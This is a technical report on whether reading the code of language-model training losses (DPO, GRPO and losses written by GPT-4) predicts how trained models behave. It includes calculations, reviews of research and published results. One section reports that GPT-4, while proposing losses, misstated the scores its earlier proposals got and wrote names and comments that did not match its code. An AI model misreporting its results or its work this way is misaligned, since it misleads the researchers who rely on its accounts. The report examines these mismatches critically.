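# Why readable training-objective code does not imply predictable training outcomes

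## What a training objective is and what reading its code tells you

A training objective, or loss, is a function that scores a model's output on some examples with a single number. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that number. This report covers losses used in the later stages of building a language model, when developers take a network that can already continue text and train it further to answer in ways people prefer or to solve mathematics problems correctly. Many of these losses fit in ten lines of Python. A loss's stated rationale is the reason its writer, usually a researcher but now sometimes another language model, gives for expecting it to work. The training outcome is how the model behaves and scores after training. The code is easy to read, but it is much less clear whether someone who has read it can predict the outcome, and that depends a good deal on what exactly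 they claim to predict.

### From a number to a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response to a prompt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call the model a policy, written π, when they treat it as a probability distribution over responses. Programs use logarithms, so they compute the log-probability of a response by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens.

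Training repeats a short cycle for each batch of examples. The loss code turns the examples' log-probabilities into one number, the loss. Automatic differentiation then computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The optimizer, which is separate code, turns the gradient into parameter changes. Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small learning rate, while optimizers such as RMSprop also rescale each component of the gradient according to its recent size. Each update changes the model very little, but the changes add up over thousands of updates to produce a substantially different model.

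The loss enters this cycle only through its slope. Add 100 to it and training produces the same model.

### DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a loss (DPO) that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Each example holds a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The code also needs a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. From these it computes the log-ratio difference ρ:

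```
ρ    = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]
loss = log(1 + exp(−βρ))
```

ρ is how much more the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one since training began. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective ties the policy to the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

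The rationale starts from an older goal, to maximize reward minus β times the KL divergence between policy and reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses y sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) splits the KL penalty into a bonus for responses that are likely under the reference model and a bonus of β times the policy's entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's responses are. It is minus their average log-probability, so it is 0 for a policy that always gives the same answer and log 4 ≈ 1.39 for one that picks evenly among four. The older goal has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues used to rewrite reward differences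 as log-ratio differences, removing the need for a reward model.

A comment in the paper's published PyTorch function describes β as the strength of the KL penalty, but the function never computes a KL divergence. In the code, β only multiplies ρ. Its connection to the penalty comes from the derivation and holds only as far as the derivation's assumptions do.

### One DPO step by hand

Before the first update, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so ρ = 0 and the loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 for any pair of responses. The slope of the loss with respect to βρ is −1/(1 + exp(βρ)), which is −0.5 at zero. With β = 0.1, the slope with respect to ρ itself is −0.05.

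The two log-probabilities have gradients g_w and g_l. The gradient of the loss is −0.05(g_w − g_l), so gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameters by 0.05η(g_w − g_l). To first order, ρ then changes by 0.05η|g_w − g_l|². This change is positive unless the two gradients are identical, so a small enough step widens the gap between the two responses. If the gradients are identical, the parameters don't move.

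The gap can widen while the preferred response becomes less probable. The preferred log-probability changes by 0.05η(|g_w|² − g_w·g_l), and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the same bracketed expression. The change is negative when the overlap between the two gradients, g_w·g_l, exceeds |g_w|². Suppose a toy model has two parameters, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). In units of 0.05η, the preferred log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one by −3. Both responses become less likely, but the gap grows by 2, so the loss falls. The loss code does not specify g_w or g_l, which depend on the starting model and the text of the two responses.

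The same freedom remains at the end of training. *C-3DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. In a version of its example, β is 1 and the reference model gives the preferred response probability 0.02 and the rejected one 0.01. A policy that raises these to 0.4 and 0.02 has ρ = log 10 and a loss of 0.095. A policy that lowers them to 0.002 and 0.0001 has the same ρ and loss, but it gives almost 99.8% of its probability to other responses, and the loss doesn't constrain which ones.

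### GRPO

DPO learns from a fixed file of pairs. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the policy write its own training examples. For each prompt, the policy as it stood before the update, π_old, samples a group of G responses o_1 to o_G. A reward model or an answer checker gives each a reward R_i. The objective is then:

```
A_i       = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)
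w_it      = π(token t of o_i) / π_old(token t of o_i)
objective = (1/G) Σ_i (1/|o_i|) Σ_t { min( w_it·A_i, clip(w_it, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A_i ) − β·KL_it }
```

Training maximizes this, so the loss is its negative. A_i is the advantage, which measures how far a response scored above or below the baseline for its prompt, in units of the group's standard deviation. The baseline here is the group mean. Every token of a response gets the same advantage. |o_i| is the length of the response in tokens, and KL_it is a per-token estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model.

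If one of four answers to a problem is right and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. The "std" in the formula is ambiguous, and a library that divides by G − 1 gives 1.5 and −0.5 instead, though the difference shrinks as the group grows. The clip limits how far one batch of samples can push the model. Once a token of the right answer is more than 1 + ε times as probable as it was under π_old, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. Division by length spreads a response's weight over its tokens. Before the division by G, a wrong answer of 100 tokens pushes down the probability of each token with weight 0.0058, and one of 1,000 tokens does so with weight 0.00058.

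Right after sampling, every ratio w_it is 1, so the objective without its KL term equals the average advantage, which is zero by construction. A plot of it can therefore stay near zero throughout a run in which the model improves a lot. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so the ratio was 1 every time the gradient was taken, and the clip, the most conspicuous part of the formula, had no effect.

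The name "GRPO" also covers several objectives, so you have to read the code to know which one a model was trained on. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL term. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) also omits it and uses the DAPO variant, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group, sets separate upper and lower clipping limits, and discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the divisions by length and by the standard deviation.

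### Three different predictions

Someone who claims to know what a loss will do may be predicting the direction of the first update on one example, the policy that would minimize the loss exactly, or the behaviour of the model that training actually produces. People conflate these predictions, though some have much stronger evidence than others.

**The first update on one example.** Here reading works, because this is calculus. Lu and colleagues write a whole family of preference losses as f(βρ), where f can be any function that returns one number. DPO is one member. A squared loss (IPO) and a hinge loss (SLiC) are two others. Their slopes with respect to βρ are:

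| Loss | f(βρ) | at βρ = 0 | at 0.5 | at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + exp(−βρ)) | −0.50 | −0.38 | −0.12 |
| IPO | (βρ − 1)² | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − βρ) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A careful reader can work out from the code how DPO, IPO and SLiC act on a single pair of responses. At the start, the derivatives of all three losses with respect to the gap are negative, so all three move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in step size. Once the gap exceeds 1, IPO narrows it, SLiC's gradient is zero, and DPO keeps widening it with a progressively weaker gradient.

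However, the guarantee holds only for one pair trained alone with a small step. In a batch of 64, the other 63 pairs also move the parameters and can shrink the gap on this one. RMSprop's rescaling still widens the gap on a lone pair at the first step, but it can change whether the preferred response's probability rises or falls.

According to DPO's rationale, training ends at the exact solution of the KL-regularized objective. This assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward, and that there is enough data to estimate those probabilities. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, which looks like a 100% preference, and no finite difference in reward can produce that.

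Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that each response has its own parameter. They show that the loss then has no minimum at any finite ρ and approaches zero only as ρ goes to infinity on every pair. A policy reaches this limit if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response any probability above zero. That includes policies that put nearly all their probability on text found nowhere in the dataset. Changing β changes how fast training approaches the limit, but not the limit itself. Real networks share parameters across responses, so the assumption of separate parameters is false as stated, but Fisch and colleagues argue that a model with billions of parameters and only a few labels per prompt comes closer to meeting it than one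 might think.

Adding samples from the starting model to the dataset does not remove the problem. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) describes a prompt with three possible answers, where *a* is slightly better than *b* and both are far better than *c*. A policy can rank *a* above *b*, put most of its probability on *c*, and still have a lower DPO loss than the reference model. This can happen because the loss averages over the pairs in the data, and few pairs include *c* if the starting model seldom wrote it.

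An experiment in the original DPO paper shows how little you can predict about the trained model from the first update and the end point. As a baseline, Rafailov and colleagues used a simpler loss that raises log π(y_w|x) and lowers log π(y_l|x) with constant weight. Up to a constant, that loss is −ρ. On a single pair, its first update points in the same direction as DPO's, and under the assumptions of Fisch and colleagues its end point is no better or worse, since both losses keep falling as ρ goes to infinity. Yet DPO matched or beat the standard reinforcement-learning method on summarization and dialogue, while the simpler loss produced summaries that degenerated into repeating the word "when". The two losses differ in how quickly the slope shrinks as ρ grows, and therefore in how far a run of a given length moves the model. A reader could have noticed that the slope of −ρ never shrinks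 and worried about it, but would have needed the learning rate and the number of steps to predict that DPO would stop in a good place.

DPO training does not always produce a good result. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tracked response probabilities while training Pythia-410M, a small open model, on a public set of human preferences. The gap between the log probabilities of preferred and rejected responses grew by 14.45, which lowers the loss. However, both kinds of response became less likely. The log probability of rejected responses fell by 26.35, and that of preferred responses fell by 11.90, which left them at about 1/150,000 of their former probability. The log probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85.

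They also measured IPO and their own version of DPO, which pushes down less on rejected responses that are already very improbable. Both widened the gap by 8.48. Under IPO, the preferred responses lost 0.95 and unrelated responses lost 7.82. Under the modified DPO, the preferred responses gained 1.17 and unrelated responses lost only 1.42. These results come from one small model, and the researchers were promoting their own method, so the sizes of these changes may not carry over to larger systems. But the results show that the quantity inside the loss can have the same value in two trained models that differ widely in how probable they make preferred and unrelated responses.

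### What the code names but does not contain

The missing information is easiest to see with the training loop written around the loss:

```
def dpo_loss(policy, reference, x, y_w, y_l, beta):
    rho = (logp(policy, y_w, x) - logp(reference, y_w, x)) \
        - (logp(policy, y_l, x) - logp(reference, y_l, x))
    return log(1 + exp(-beta * rho))

policy    = load(starting_model)
reference = freeze(copy(policy))
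for step in range(num_steps):
    x, y_w, y_l = next_batch(preference_data)
    loss   = mean(dpo_loss(policy, reference, x, y_w, y_l, beta))
    policy = optimizer.update(policy, gradient(loss))
```

People usually call the function at the top the loss. It takes the policy as an input but doesn't specify which model that is. `preference_data` refers to thousands of texts and somebody's judgement of them. `optimizer` and `num_steps` appear only in the training loop.

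Published runs use quite different settings. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop, batches of 64 pairs and a learning rate that rises to 0.000001 over the first 150 steps. Mouiche and Bahi used half that learning rate, batches of 4, and five or six passes over the data. Training also requires a source for the responses in the pairs. The DPO recipe samples them from the reference model, but when a public dataset came from a model that was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first trained a substitute on the preferred responses.

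In GRPO, each update changes the policy, which then generates the group of answers used to compute the next gradient, so these answers do not exist until training is under way. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, each at most 1,024 tokens long, for about 144,000 questions from the training data of two English-language benchmarks. Accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, although neither the objective nor the questions contained any Chinese.

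Even the reference model can change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO in the same paper, each new round copies the current policy into the reference model and continues training the reward model. The line of code that computes the KL term stays the same, but it measures divergence from a different model in each round.

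## Four views on how much the code reveals in advance

Loss code leaves out the data, the starting model and the optimizer, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. They rarely argue the point directly, but anyone who derives a loss, repairs one or searches for a new one has to assume something about how well the formula predicts the results of training. Four assumptions recur.

### The formula shows the main effects

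On the first view, a loss is a short piece of mathematics, and someone who works through it carefully will learn most of what it does. The derivation of DPO is the best case for this. Rafailov and colleagues start from reward minus a KL penalty, which this policy maximizes:

```
π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)
```

Here r is the reward, and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Suppose one response earns 0.1 more reward than another. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(1) ≈ 2.7, and with β = 0.5 by only exp(0.2) ≈ 1.2. If you solve the equation for r and subtract the rewards of two responses, Z(x) cancels because it is the same for both, leaving βρ. So if the derivation's assumptions hold, a reader knows before training which policy minimizes the DPO loss.

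Rafailov and colleagues also read the gradient term by term. It "increases the likelihood of the preferred completions", lowers the likelihood of the rejected ones, and gives more weight to pairs on which ρ is still low or negative.

Liu and colleagues read GRPO in the same way. They argue that its division by length favours shorter responses when the answer is right and penalizes longer ones less when it is wrong. Responses grew steadily longer while DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, and many people took this as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues reply that the growth "may also be attributed to a bias inherent in the GRPO" objective. They find a second bias in the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very hard and very easy questions. In a group of 64 answers, it multiplies the advantages by about 8 if one answer is right and by 2 if half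 are.

The same view gives researchers a reason to search for losses in symbolic form. In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) ran an automatic search over losses built from simple operations, for agents that play games and solve control tasks. They claim that one advantage of such a loss is that it "can be interpreted analytically". One loss they found is 0.1·Q + (Q − Y)², where Q is the network's estimate of future reward after an action and Y is the target for that estimate. With Y fixed, the derivative 0.1 + 2(Q − Y) is zero at Q = Y − 0.05, so you can tell without training that the first term pulls the estimates down. But Y comes from an older copy of the network, so the shortfalls compound, and this calculation no longer gives their size.

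### The formula needs a model of learning added to it

Other researchers think prediction is possible, but only if you add a description of the data and of how the network learns from it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, study what they call likelihood displacement, in which the preferred response becomes less probable even as the preference loss falls. This can happen because lowering the loss "only requires increasing the gap" between the preferred and dispreferred responses, so they look inside the network for what determines whether it does.

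A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, the hidden embedding, and has a vector W for each token. The inner product of h and W is the token's logit, a score that the model converts into a probability. Suppose we train a model to prefer "No" to "Never", where W is (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes". Training moves h in the direction of W for "No" minus W for "Never", which is (1, 0). A step of that size changes the logit of "Never" by −2, that of "No" by −1 and that of "Yes" by +1. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. Training also adjusts the W vectors of "No" and "Never", which helps "No", so the outcome depends on the sizes of all these vectors.

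For longer responses, Razin and colleagues add up the hidden embeddings along the preferred response to get H_w and along the rejected one to get H_l. Their score, centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES), is H_w·H_l − |H_w|². It has the same form as the condition for displacement in a single DPO step, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score indicates a risk of displacement, and computing it takes one pass of the starting model over the dataset, with no training. The theory behind CHES simplifies by treating hidden embeddings as parameters that training can adjust freely. In general, the theory also does little to identify which other responses will gain probability.

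Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, ask how an update on one example changes the model's confidence on another. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies this approach to models that take images as well as text. For a small learning rate η, it approximates the change in the second example's logits as −η·K·G, where G is the slope of the loss with respect to the first example's logits and K measures how much the two examples' logits depend on the same parameters. The loss formula specifies how to compute G, but K comes from the network.

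Ren and Sutherland's account of DPO centres on what they call the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, each response has its own logit, and a training step pushes down the third. With a step size of 1, the third logit falls by 0.99, and the other two rise by 0.90 and 0.09, in proportion to their probabilities. The new probabilities are 0.956, 0.0425 and 0.0016. The most likely response has gained probability, while the second has lost more than half of its own, even though the step didn't target it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that the effect is stronger when the rejected response is already improbable, as it becomes with continued DPO training.

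*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats the squeezing effect and likelihood displacement as two names for one phenomenon. But Razin and colleagues' theory predicts trouble from pairs with similar responses, while Ren and Sutherland's predicts it from pairs whose rejected response the model is very unlikely to write. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization* attributes the problem to directions in which the loss has high curvature, and proposes a different optimization method to fix it. So researchers who agree that the formula needs a theory of learning haven't settled on one.

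In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) develop a theory of the optimizer. On the curve ½Sx², each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS, so it overshoots by more and more once the curvature S exceeds 2/η. Neural networks typically reach this threshold and then oscillate around it without diverging, which makes their exact path hard to calculate. Cohen and colleagues derive an equation, the central flow, for the path with the oscillations averaged out, and they claim that it predicts long training runs "with a high degree of numerical accuracy".

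The equation covers only training on the whole dataset at once, without momentum (a common addition that carries part of each step over into the next). Solving it takes so much computation that it is feasible only for small networks. Its predictions are also "at the abstraction level of the loss landscape", so someone would still have to translate them into claims about what the network learns.

### Only a full run tells

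In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) use language models to write complete update rules, including the loss, for agents in simulated control tasks. They hold that the quality of such a rule "can only be assessed through complete training runs". A small edit to the code can fundamentally change how training behaves, and settings that stabilize one rule often fail for another, so you can infer little about a rule's score from the score of a similar one. They therefore train every candidate 25 times, five times on each of five tasks.

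Even a training run tests a rule at only one setting of its internal constants. Sygkounas and colleagues warn that a fixed setting can make a good rule look bad, and they tune the best rules again after the search.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, base their search for language-model losses on the same premise. Their system, POISE, uses a language model to propose changes to GRPO. It trains a small model with each proposal it selects, then stores the scores and a written diagnosis to inform later proposals. Each new hypothesis, they write, "requires time-consuming, resource-intensive training and evaluation". This position is most persuasive when the candidates are close. Two variants of GRPO may both plainly push a model towards right answers, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell from the code which will score two points higher.

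### Small runs forecast large ones

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) offer a way to forecast results without understanding the loss. They plot a model's score on held-out problems against the amount of computation used for reinforcement learning, fit an S-shaped curve to the early part, and extend it. The curve has a ceiling and a parameter for how quickly the score approaches it, so you can compare two losses by their curves.

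Forecasting from a small run is attractive because the run already includes the actual data, optimizer and bugs, which a theorist would have to model one by one. But the forecast covers only the quantities someone plotted. An accuracy curve doesn't show whether answers are becoming longer or less varied, and extending it assumes that nothing new happens later in the run.

### What all four accept

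None of these researchers thinks the code is useless, or that it is enough to predict the outcome of training. Rafailov and colleagues leave open how overoptimization, in which true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising, would appear under DPO, and whether their results hold for models with far more than the 6 billion parameters they tried. Liu and colleagues point out that popular programs for PPO, an older reinforcement-learning method, divide by response length although PPO's formula does not, so someone who reads the formula correctly can still be wrong about what the program does. Co-Reyes and colleagues searched through some 20,000 candidate losses, selected some by how well agents learned with them, and interpreted those afterwards.

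Researchers who insist on full runs also read code before they train anything. POISE ranks proposals by logical consistency and expected improvement, among other things, and trains with only the highest-ranked one. Sygkounas and colleagues show a language model the code of an evolved rule and ask it to suggest plausible ranges for the constants.

Some checks need no judgement. Co-Reyes and colleagues' program rejects any loss that does not output a single number or whose output has no connection to the policy's parameters. It also compares each new loss with earlier ones on 10 random inputs, to avoid training with the same function twice. It then tries the loss on an easy pole-balancing task and drops it if the agent does badly, in effect using a small run as a forecast. Everyone accepts that quick checks can eliminate some losses, but they disagree about how to rank the ones that survive.

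### Predicting a failure and explaining it afterwards

Much of the evidence for the first two views comes from failures that researchers noticed in training and then traced back to the formula. This is weaker evidence than a successful prediction made before the run, which could have turned out to be wrong. An explanation after the fact only has to fit a known outcome, and a formula with several terms usually contains something that fits.

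GRPO's division by length is a good example, because it pushes length in opposite directions for right and wrong answers. Liu and colleagues used it to explain why responses grew longer, but the same term could have explained shorter responses too. To predict the direction, you would need to know how often the model is wrong and how the lengths of its answers vary, and neither is in the formula. They then ran a better test by removing the term and training again, because the lengths could have stayed the same.

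Readers could see from the DPO formula, before any training, that preferred responses might not become more probable. Rafailov and colleagues' introduction accurately describes the update as raising the "relative log probability of preferred to dispreferred responses". Their later explanation of the gradient omits "relative" and says that the preferred response becomes more probable, which the formula does not guarantee. Several groups then saw preferred responses become less probable in training, and Razin and colleagues developed their theory to explain it. The theory became predictive once they used it to derive the CHES score, which anyone can compute for a new dataset before training on it.

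Noticing that a formula permits a failure falls well short of predicting one. Nothing in DPO's formula rules out likelihood displacement, yet Razin and colleagues acknowledge that people have used the method successfully, and they infer that displacement may often be harmless. A reader who listed every failure a formula permits would catch some real ones and raise many false alarms. People have little reason to publish false alarms, so the literature probably makes reading formulas look more reliable than it is.

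### The disputed questions

1. Do stated rationales predict results? If the first view is right, a loss with a sound rationale should be more likely to work. If only full runs tell, a rationale is useful for generating candidates, but it shouldn't change how much you expect from one. Testing this requires rationales from before training, including those for losses that failed.

2. Are failures visible in the formula beforehand, or do researchers only explain them afterwards? Razin and colleagues would say that the formula shows what can go wrong, while the data and the starting model determine whether it will. A fair test would also count the warnings that came to nothing.

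3. How much do the data, the optimizer and the implementation change? If they only make every loss somewhat better or worse, you can still compare losses by reading them. If they change which loss comes out ahead, you can't.

4. Does behaviour carry over to larger scale? Khatri and colleagues' approach depends on this, but so does much of the work that relies on full runs. Xia and colleagues search with a model of 1.5 billion parameters because it lets them iterate quickly. For anyone who wants to use the winning loss on a much larger model, their full runs are small runs.

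## Did the rationales of losses written by language models predict their results?

Researchers seldom publish the rationales for loss functions that failed, so their papers can't show how often a sensible rationale leads to a good result. The record is better for losses written by language models, because people who search for losses this way usually ask the model for a rationale along with the code and keep the replies.

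### GPT-4's first proposals

Lu and colleagues ran such a search with GPT-4 in 2024. They asked it to write functions that take the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss and return a number. Each reply had to contain a "thought", a name and the Python code, in that order. Unit tests checked that the code ran and that its output had the right shape. If the code failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. Each valid loss then replaced the DPO loss in the last stage of training a 7-billion-parameter chat model, with β fixed at 0.05 and the other settings unchanged.

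The researchers scored each trained model on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades from 0 to 10. They also used GPT-4 to write the losses. Its first prompt contained the code and scores of four losses written by people, of which DPO scored highest, at 7.888. After testing each new loss, they gave GPT-4 the score and it wrote the next one. They evaluated about 100 losses in all.

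The published log of one run opens with these four proposals:

| Proposal | GPT-4's reason | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a margin of 0.1 subtracted from ρ | A buffer makes learning more robust | 7.709 |
| DPO with a margin that depends on confidence | Confident mistakes cost more | 7.519 |
| DPO loss plus SLiC loss | It keeps the benefits of both | 7.738 |
| Twice the DPO loss plus half the SLiC loss | The DPO part accounts for confidence | 7.856 |

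All four reasons sound sensible, but the losses all scored below DPO. GPT-4 also misstated the scores it based its next ideas on. In its second thought, it wrote that the margin loss had beaten SLiC and IPO, though that loss had scored lower than both. In its fourth, it wrote that the sum of DPO and SLiC had slightly beaten DPO, though the sum had scored 0.15 lower.

GPT-4's margin loss was in effect the same as DPO. The code multiplies the margin by β along with ρ, so a margin of 0.1 shifts βρ by only 0.005, which changes the slope of the loss by at most 0.5% at any value of ρ. Yet the margin loss scored 0.18 lower than DPO. The margin can hardly have caused that drop, and chance in training, in sampling the answers or in grading them is a more likely cause. If so, a difference of 0.18 between two losses on this test is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

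Reading the code is more informative for the confidence margin. Let a be the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus that for the rejected one, and let b be the same difference for the reference model. DPO uses ρ = a − b, and GPT-4 subtracted |a| − |b| from this. If a and b are both positive, the result is zero, so the loss is log 2 whatever the policy does. If a is positive and b is negative, the result is −2b, which the policy can't change either. The loss has a gradient only when a is negative, meaning that the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. On those pairs it pushes harder than DPO, as GPT-4 intended. Longer responses tend to have lower probability, so which pairs have no gradient depends largely on the lengths of the two responses. A careful reader would have expected this loss to do worse than DPO, and it had the lowest score of the four,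 though only in a single run.

Lu and colleagues also tested how much the reasons helped the search, on the smaller problem of finding losses for an image classifier. The search worked about equally well whether or not GPT-4 was given its earlier reasons, but it did worse when GPT-4 wasn't given the scores.

### The best losses on other tests

After the search, Lu and colleagues listed seven losses that had beaten DPO and tested them on tasks not used to choose them. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge, itself a version of GPT-4, prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. For the last column, they trained the same starting model to summarize Reddit posts and compared its summaries with those it wrote before this training.

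| Loss | MT-Bench | Wins against GPT-4 (%) | Summaries: wins against the starting model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 | 54.38 |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68 | 52.55 |
| AQL | 7.953 | 11.11 | 46.00 |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 | 55.34 |
| AQFL | 7.931 | 13.63 | 49.56 |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 | 50.35 |
| LRML | 7.916 | 13.21 | 53.46 |
| PFL | 7.900 | 8.15 | 44.12 |

DBAQL scored highest in the search but slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. LRML ranked sixth of the seven new losses in the search but scored 2 points above DPO on AlpacaEval. Lu and colleagues chose it as their main discovery because its results were consistent, and named it DiscoPOP. AQL and PFL both scored above DPO in the search, but summaries from models trained with them lost to the starting model's more often than they won. Across the seven new losses, the rank correlation between the first two columns is about 0.3,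 where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

I don't think the MT-Bench column contains much information about which of the seven is best, and the published DPO scores support this reading.

A DPO model released by other developers and trained on nominally the same recipe scored 7.810. This is 0.078 below the DPO model from the search, a gap as large as the one between DBAQL and PFL. DBAQL's lead over DPO totals about 14 points across 160 graded answers. If 100 equally good losses differed only by luck, the best would still score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average.

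The AlpacaEval differences are larger, but each score has a standard error of about 1 point. LRML's lead over DPO is about 1.4 standard errors of the difference, if the two errors are independent. Lu and colleagues say the differences among the top losses are mostly not significant.

### Names and comments that do not match the code

GPT-4 left short explanations in the names of its losses and in code comments. Several of these explanations are wrong, and you can check them against the code without training anything.

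DBAQL stands for "dynamic blended adaptive quantile loss". Its code computes a quantile but never uses it. The variance of ρ within the batch sets the mix of a DPO term and an exponential term, exp(−βρ). Each device processed two pairs at a time. By calculation, once their values of ρ differ by 3, the DPO term has 99% of the weight, and the loss is almost DPO with β = 0.056.

Before that, the variance has a side effect that is not described in the name or the comments. Near the start, the exponential term is larger than the DPO term, so the optimizer can lower the loss just by making the two values of ρ differ more. When they differ by 1, this pushes the lower one down about four times as hard as the preference terms push it up.

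AQL uses its quantile, but the quantile always lies between 0.495 and 0.505 because the code recomputes it from 0.5 on every call without storing the result. A comment nonetheless describes it as moving.

PADLL and PFL weight mistakes in opposite ways. According to its comments, PFL emphasizes pairs the policy gets wrong, and its code doubles the loss on those pairs and halves it on the rest. PADLL has a constant named "mismatch penalty", which suggests the same idea, but the code uses it to halve the loss on pairs where ρ is negative. On AlpacaEval, PADLL had the highest win rate against GPT-4 and PFL the lowest. This gap can't be attributed to the weighting alone, because PFL also omits β, which makes its slope at the start at least ten times as steep.

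So reading the code can show that a loss does not implement its rationale. Such mismatches would have predicted the scores poorly, since DBAQL and AQL took the top two places in the search and PADLL did best on AlpacaEval.

### A loss that starts in the wrong direction

CELL and LRML are both blends of the DPO loss and the exponential loss. CELL gives each a weight of one half. LRML changes the weights as training proceeds:

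```
x    = βρ
gate = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/τ))            with τ = 0.05
loss = (1 − gate)·log(1 + exp(−x)) + gate·exp(−x)
```

The paper's printed versions of this formula differ in two signs, but GPT-4's code shows that the one above is correct.

Lu and colleagues explain that the exponential part dominates when ρ is large and "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". But the exponential's slope is 1 + exp(−x) times the DPO loss's slope, which is 8.4 times at x = −2 but only 1.14 times at x = 2. The two losses differ a lot when the policy favours the rejected response, but LRML turns the exponential off there. Where the exponential dominates, it soon behaves much like the DPO loss.

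What sets LRML apart is the switch between them. At x = 0 the exponential loss is 1 and the DPO loss is 0.693, so moving weight to the exponential raises the total. The slope there has three parts:

```
moving the gate:     (0.25/0.05) · (1 − 0.693)  =  +1.534
DPO part:            0.5 · (−0.5)               =  −0.250
exponential part:    0.5 · (−1)                 =  −0.500
total                                           =  +0.784
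```

DPO's slope at this point is −0.5. LRML's slope, calculated from the published code, is positive, so gradient descent lowers ρ and the first step favours the rejected response. The paper notes something odd at the same point but describes it as "negative gradients", which contradicts this calculation and would be normal for a preference loss. The phrase may mean that the update makes ρ negative.

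Here are the two losses at β = 0.05, with slopes taken with respect to βρ:

| ρ | βρ | DPO loss | DPO slope | LRML loss | LRML slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −0.5 | 0.974 | −0.62 | 0.974 | −0.62 |
| −2.37 | −0.119 | 0.754 | −0.53 | 0.786 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.50 | 0.847 | +0.78 |
| 1.44 | 0.072 | 0.658 | −0.48 | 0.878 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.474 | −0.38 | 0.607 | −0.61 |

LRML has a local minimum at ρ = −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ = 1.44. (The paper labels these positions as values of βρ, but the losses it reports there match the formula only if the positions are values of ρ at β = 0.05.) If you trained on a single pair in small steps, ρ would settle at −2.37. The probability of the rejected response relative to the preferred one would then be about 11 times what it was at the start.

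Batching doesn't correct the first step, because every pair starts at ρ = 0, where the slope is the same. LRML's initial gradient is therefore −1.57 times DPO's. AdamW, the optimizer in these runs, rescales each component of the gradient, so LRML's first step is almost exactly the reverse of DPO's.

Yet at β = 0.05, LRML's answers beat the starting model's in 79.3% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 78.7%. CELL's starting slope of −0.75 is in the intended direction and steeper than DPO's, but CELL won only 72%. Against GPT-4, LRML won 13.21% and CELL 10.27%. Someone who chose between the two by calculating their slopes before training would have kept CELL and rejected LRML, although LRML did better in both comparisons.

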